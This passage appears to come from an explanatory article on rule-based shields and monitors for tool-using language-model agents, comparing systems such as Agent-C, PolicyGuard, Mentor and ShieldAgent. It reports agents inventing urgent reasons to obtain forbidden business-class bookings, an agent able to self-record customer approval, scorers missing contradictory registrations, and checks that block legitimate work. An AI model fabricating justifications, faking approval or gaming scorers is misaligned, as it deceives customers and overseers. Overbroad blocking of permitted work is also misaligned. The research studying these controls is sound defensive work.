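In Pac-Man, penalties tuned for one learning algorithm sometimes worked badly for another, but Agent-C has no penalties to tune. Customer-service agents can also usually decline a request or pass it to a person, so a blocked tool call rarely leaves them with only forbidden options, as can happen when Pac-Man is caught between two ghosts.

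The enforcement software depends somewhat on the model. For models with public weights, Agent-C can rewind to the start of a tool call and have the model continue differently. The suppliers of Claude and GPT-5 do not reveal the probabilities this requires, so for those models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. When Kamath and colleagues used this cruder method on Qwen3-8B, task completion in the shop fell from 42% to 37%, still without violations. Enforcement also increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

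Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, ran a similar test with 45 rules for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that their software's decisions match the temporal logic. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, worked under the same rules. The rules reduced the number of forbidden calls that changed the database from at least 33 to zero. Task success was 72.7% without the rules and 70.9% with them, a difference that is not statistically significant.

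A language model used as a judge still flagged breaches of the written company policy in 6.5% of the guarded episodes, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, but its assessment also covered requirements that the 45 rules leave out, so an agent can follow every formal rule and still violate the policy behind them.

Fixed rules can also help one model and hinder another. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard, an earlier system whose checks are short Python programs. They generated the checks once and reused them with three models on 50 airline tasks. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the tasks and change a booking in the other 26. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in all four attempts.

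| Model | Refusals, without → with checks | Changes, without → with checks | All tasks, without → with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 75% → 88% | 19% → 19% | 46% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% → 100% | 50% → 19% | 72% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% → 79% | 23% → 12% | 48% → 44% |

All three models refused more reliably with the checks. But the checks also blocked legitimate changes, and performance on these fell most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had handled them best. The effect on the task therefore varied by model, much as supervision ruined Pac-Man's play in one maze and left it intact in another.

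These systems are hard to rank against each other. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that developers tend to introduce each one with its own benchmark. The paper tested checks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that they had no significant effect.

### Telling a blocked agent what to do

A blocked agent may try the same action again. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a travel task in which the customer wanted a business-class seat that company rules did not allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight.

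Mentor is a shield like those used in reinforcement learning. The agent's actions are tool calls, and the shield enforces temporal formulas that Mentor's software extracts from a company manual. It blocks calls that would make compliance impossible and marks those that bring the agent closer to fulfilling an outstanding duty. A separate solver handles numerical and text arguments.

Suppose the manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when economy is full. If an agent starts by trying to book a train, Mentor blocks the booking and advises checking the distance. The check returns 700 km, so flights are allowed. If the agent then tries to book business class, Mentor blocks that too and suggests the same booking in economy. Mentor also prevents the agent from finishing before the booking is confirmed, although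 in these tests it stopped enforcing this after 25 calls.

Anand and colleagues built one shield for each of four workflows and used each one with six models. The share of successful, compliant runs rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. On airline tasks, Llama 3.1, a small model, went from 24% to 60%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 67%, the only combination that did not improve. Advice did not always beat plain blocking. With Qwen3.6 on office IT tasks, AgentSpec, which blocks, reached 84%, and Mentor, which advises, reached 79%.

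The agent also has to act on the advice, but Llama 3.1 sometimes kept repeating blocked calls. For such models, Anand and colleagues can change word probabilities during text generation, setting them to zero for words that lead to a forbidden call and raising them for words that lead to a useful one. This helped Llama 3.1, but it needs a new implementation for each new model or tool-call format.

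Sankar and colleagues found a similar difference between models. Including the broken rule and a hint in refusals raised task success for four of their five models but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### Labels from conversations

Some labels are easier to obtain for language-model agents than for robots. A tool call has a name and arguments, so software can detect without a camera that an agent is about to cancel a flight. It is harder to establish whether the customer agreed. Kang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements are procedural, such as getting explicit confirmation after showing the customer a summary. ToolGuard's checks cannot enforce these requirements because they have no access to the conversation.

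Agent-C works around this with an extra tool that records the customer's approval. The agent calls the tool itself, so it would pass the check even if it called the tool without asking the customer. Sankar and colleagues instead accept a confirmation only from a trusted source outside the model, tie it to the exact action and let the agent use it only once.

In PolicyGuard, a second language model reads the conversation and judges each call against the policy. This raised the share of tasks solved in all four attempts to 58% for GPT 5.4, 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a GPT 5.4 judge, it allowed no booking changes in 104 runs. In the main tests the judge was always the same model as the agent, so changing the agent also changed the judge, even though the policy stayed fixed.

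Mentor uses a language model only for labelling, which reduces the customer's request and any free text from the tools to a small set of facts. The rest of the shield is deterministic software. Mentor determines whether a trip is urgent from the original request, before the agent acts. This matters because unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason to get business class.

The choice of labelling model can determine whether the shield is worth having. In one workflow, a Qwen3 agent solved 80% of tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but only 5% when Qwen3 did. Without a shield, it solved 33% under a stricter standard that required success in all five runs. In the shop workflow, however, the choice of labeller made little difference. A small model that Anand and colleagues had trained on GPT-4.1's labels from other workflows did almost as well as GPT-4.1 in most cases,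 so a labeller can be reused across workflows.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which used recorded runs rather than live agents, similarly finds that how useful a formal check was depended as much on what the record contained as on what the rule language could express.

Missing labels distort scores too. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer of SOP-Bench, another test suite, ignores the arguments of tool calls. In 68% of the patient-registration runs scored as successes, an unshielded Qwen3 agent had registered a patient with data that contradicted its own lookups.

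### Rules extracted by a model

A language model can translate the rules in company manuals, sometimes very well. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version of the shop's rules for Agent-C, Qwen3-8B scored exactly as it had under the handwritten version.

Wang and colleagues had more mixed results with OpenAI's o1. The rules o1 wrote stopped 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, they report a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so the rules rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than a quarter of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples, and others were too broad. When asked to prevent harm from spilled liquids, o1 banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

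Anand and colleagues try to catch such errors by having one model write the rules and another write sample runs, labelled as compliant or not. Software looks for disagreements between the two, and the models revise until none remain or they reach a limit. Agreement is evidence that the rules are right, but not proof, because both models can misread the manual in the same way. Results also depend on which model writes the rules. A Qwen3 agent solved 64% of the IT tasks on all three attempts when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and 34% when a Claude Sonnet model did.

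In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) accept that some extracted rules will be wrong. GPT-4o extracts temporal formulas from laws and company handbooks, splits up vague ones and merges duplicates. The system then learns a weight for each rule from runs labelled safe or unsafe. To judge an action, it scores both taking the action and not taking it, based on the weights of the rules each option satisfies. It allows the action if the difference between the two scores is above a threshold.

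Unlike the penalties in a restraining bolt, these weights do not have to exceed a task reward. But they also come from particular data, and they allow other rules to override a correct rule as well as a mistaken one. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, the system judged 90% to 92% of runs correctly and raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of safe ones.

A system that applies its rules without weights avoids this uncertainty, but a wrong rule still gives the same wrong answer every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules of this kind, warns that determinism does not guarantee correctness.

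### A new website or a new set of tools

Chen and colleagues also attached ShieldAgent to a single web agent on six websites and measured what share of its completed tasks complied with the policy. Compliance rose on all six, for example from 23% to 51% on the programming site GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map site. The system draws its rules partly from each platform's own policies, so the experiment tests whether the method transfers between sites rather than whether a fixed set of norms does.

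Sankar and colleagues reused one policy template across seven applications in a benchmark of attacks on agents. The template needed a description of what each tool reads or changes, and people had to review 199 of these descriptions. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the experiment gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. Success was unaffected in the telephone application, where legitimate tasks required no changes. The template's effect on legitimate tasks therefore depends on the permissions that someone supplies for each application.

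An agent's tools may not provide the events that a rule mentions. *Tether* (2026) illustrates this with a rule against uploading a copy of a confidential file unless the agent has since rewritten it. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to them directly. If it has only a general command line, every event is a text string, so the rule becomes an approximation that has to recognise copying however the agent types it.

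The merchant's ban on *extract* likewise failed silently for an agent whose action was called *chop*. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by having their software refuse any call that no rule expressly permits, including general commands whose effects it cannot model. The agent is therefore less useful when given an unfamiliar tool, because it cannot use the tool until a person has described what it does.
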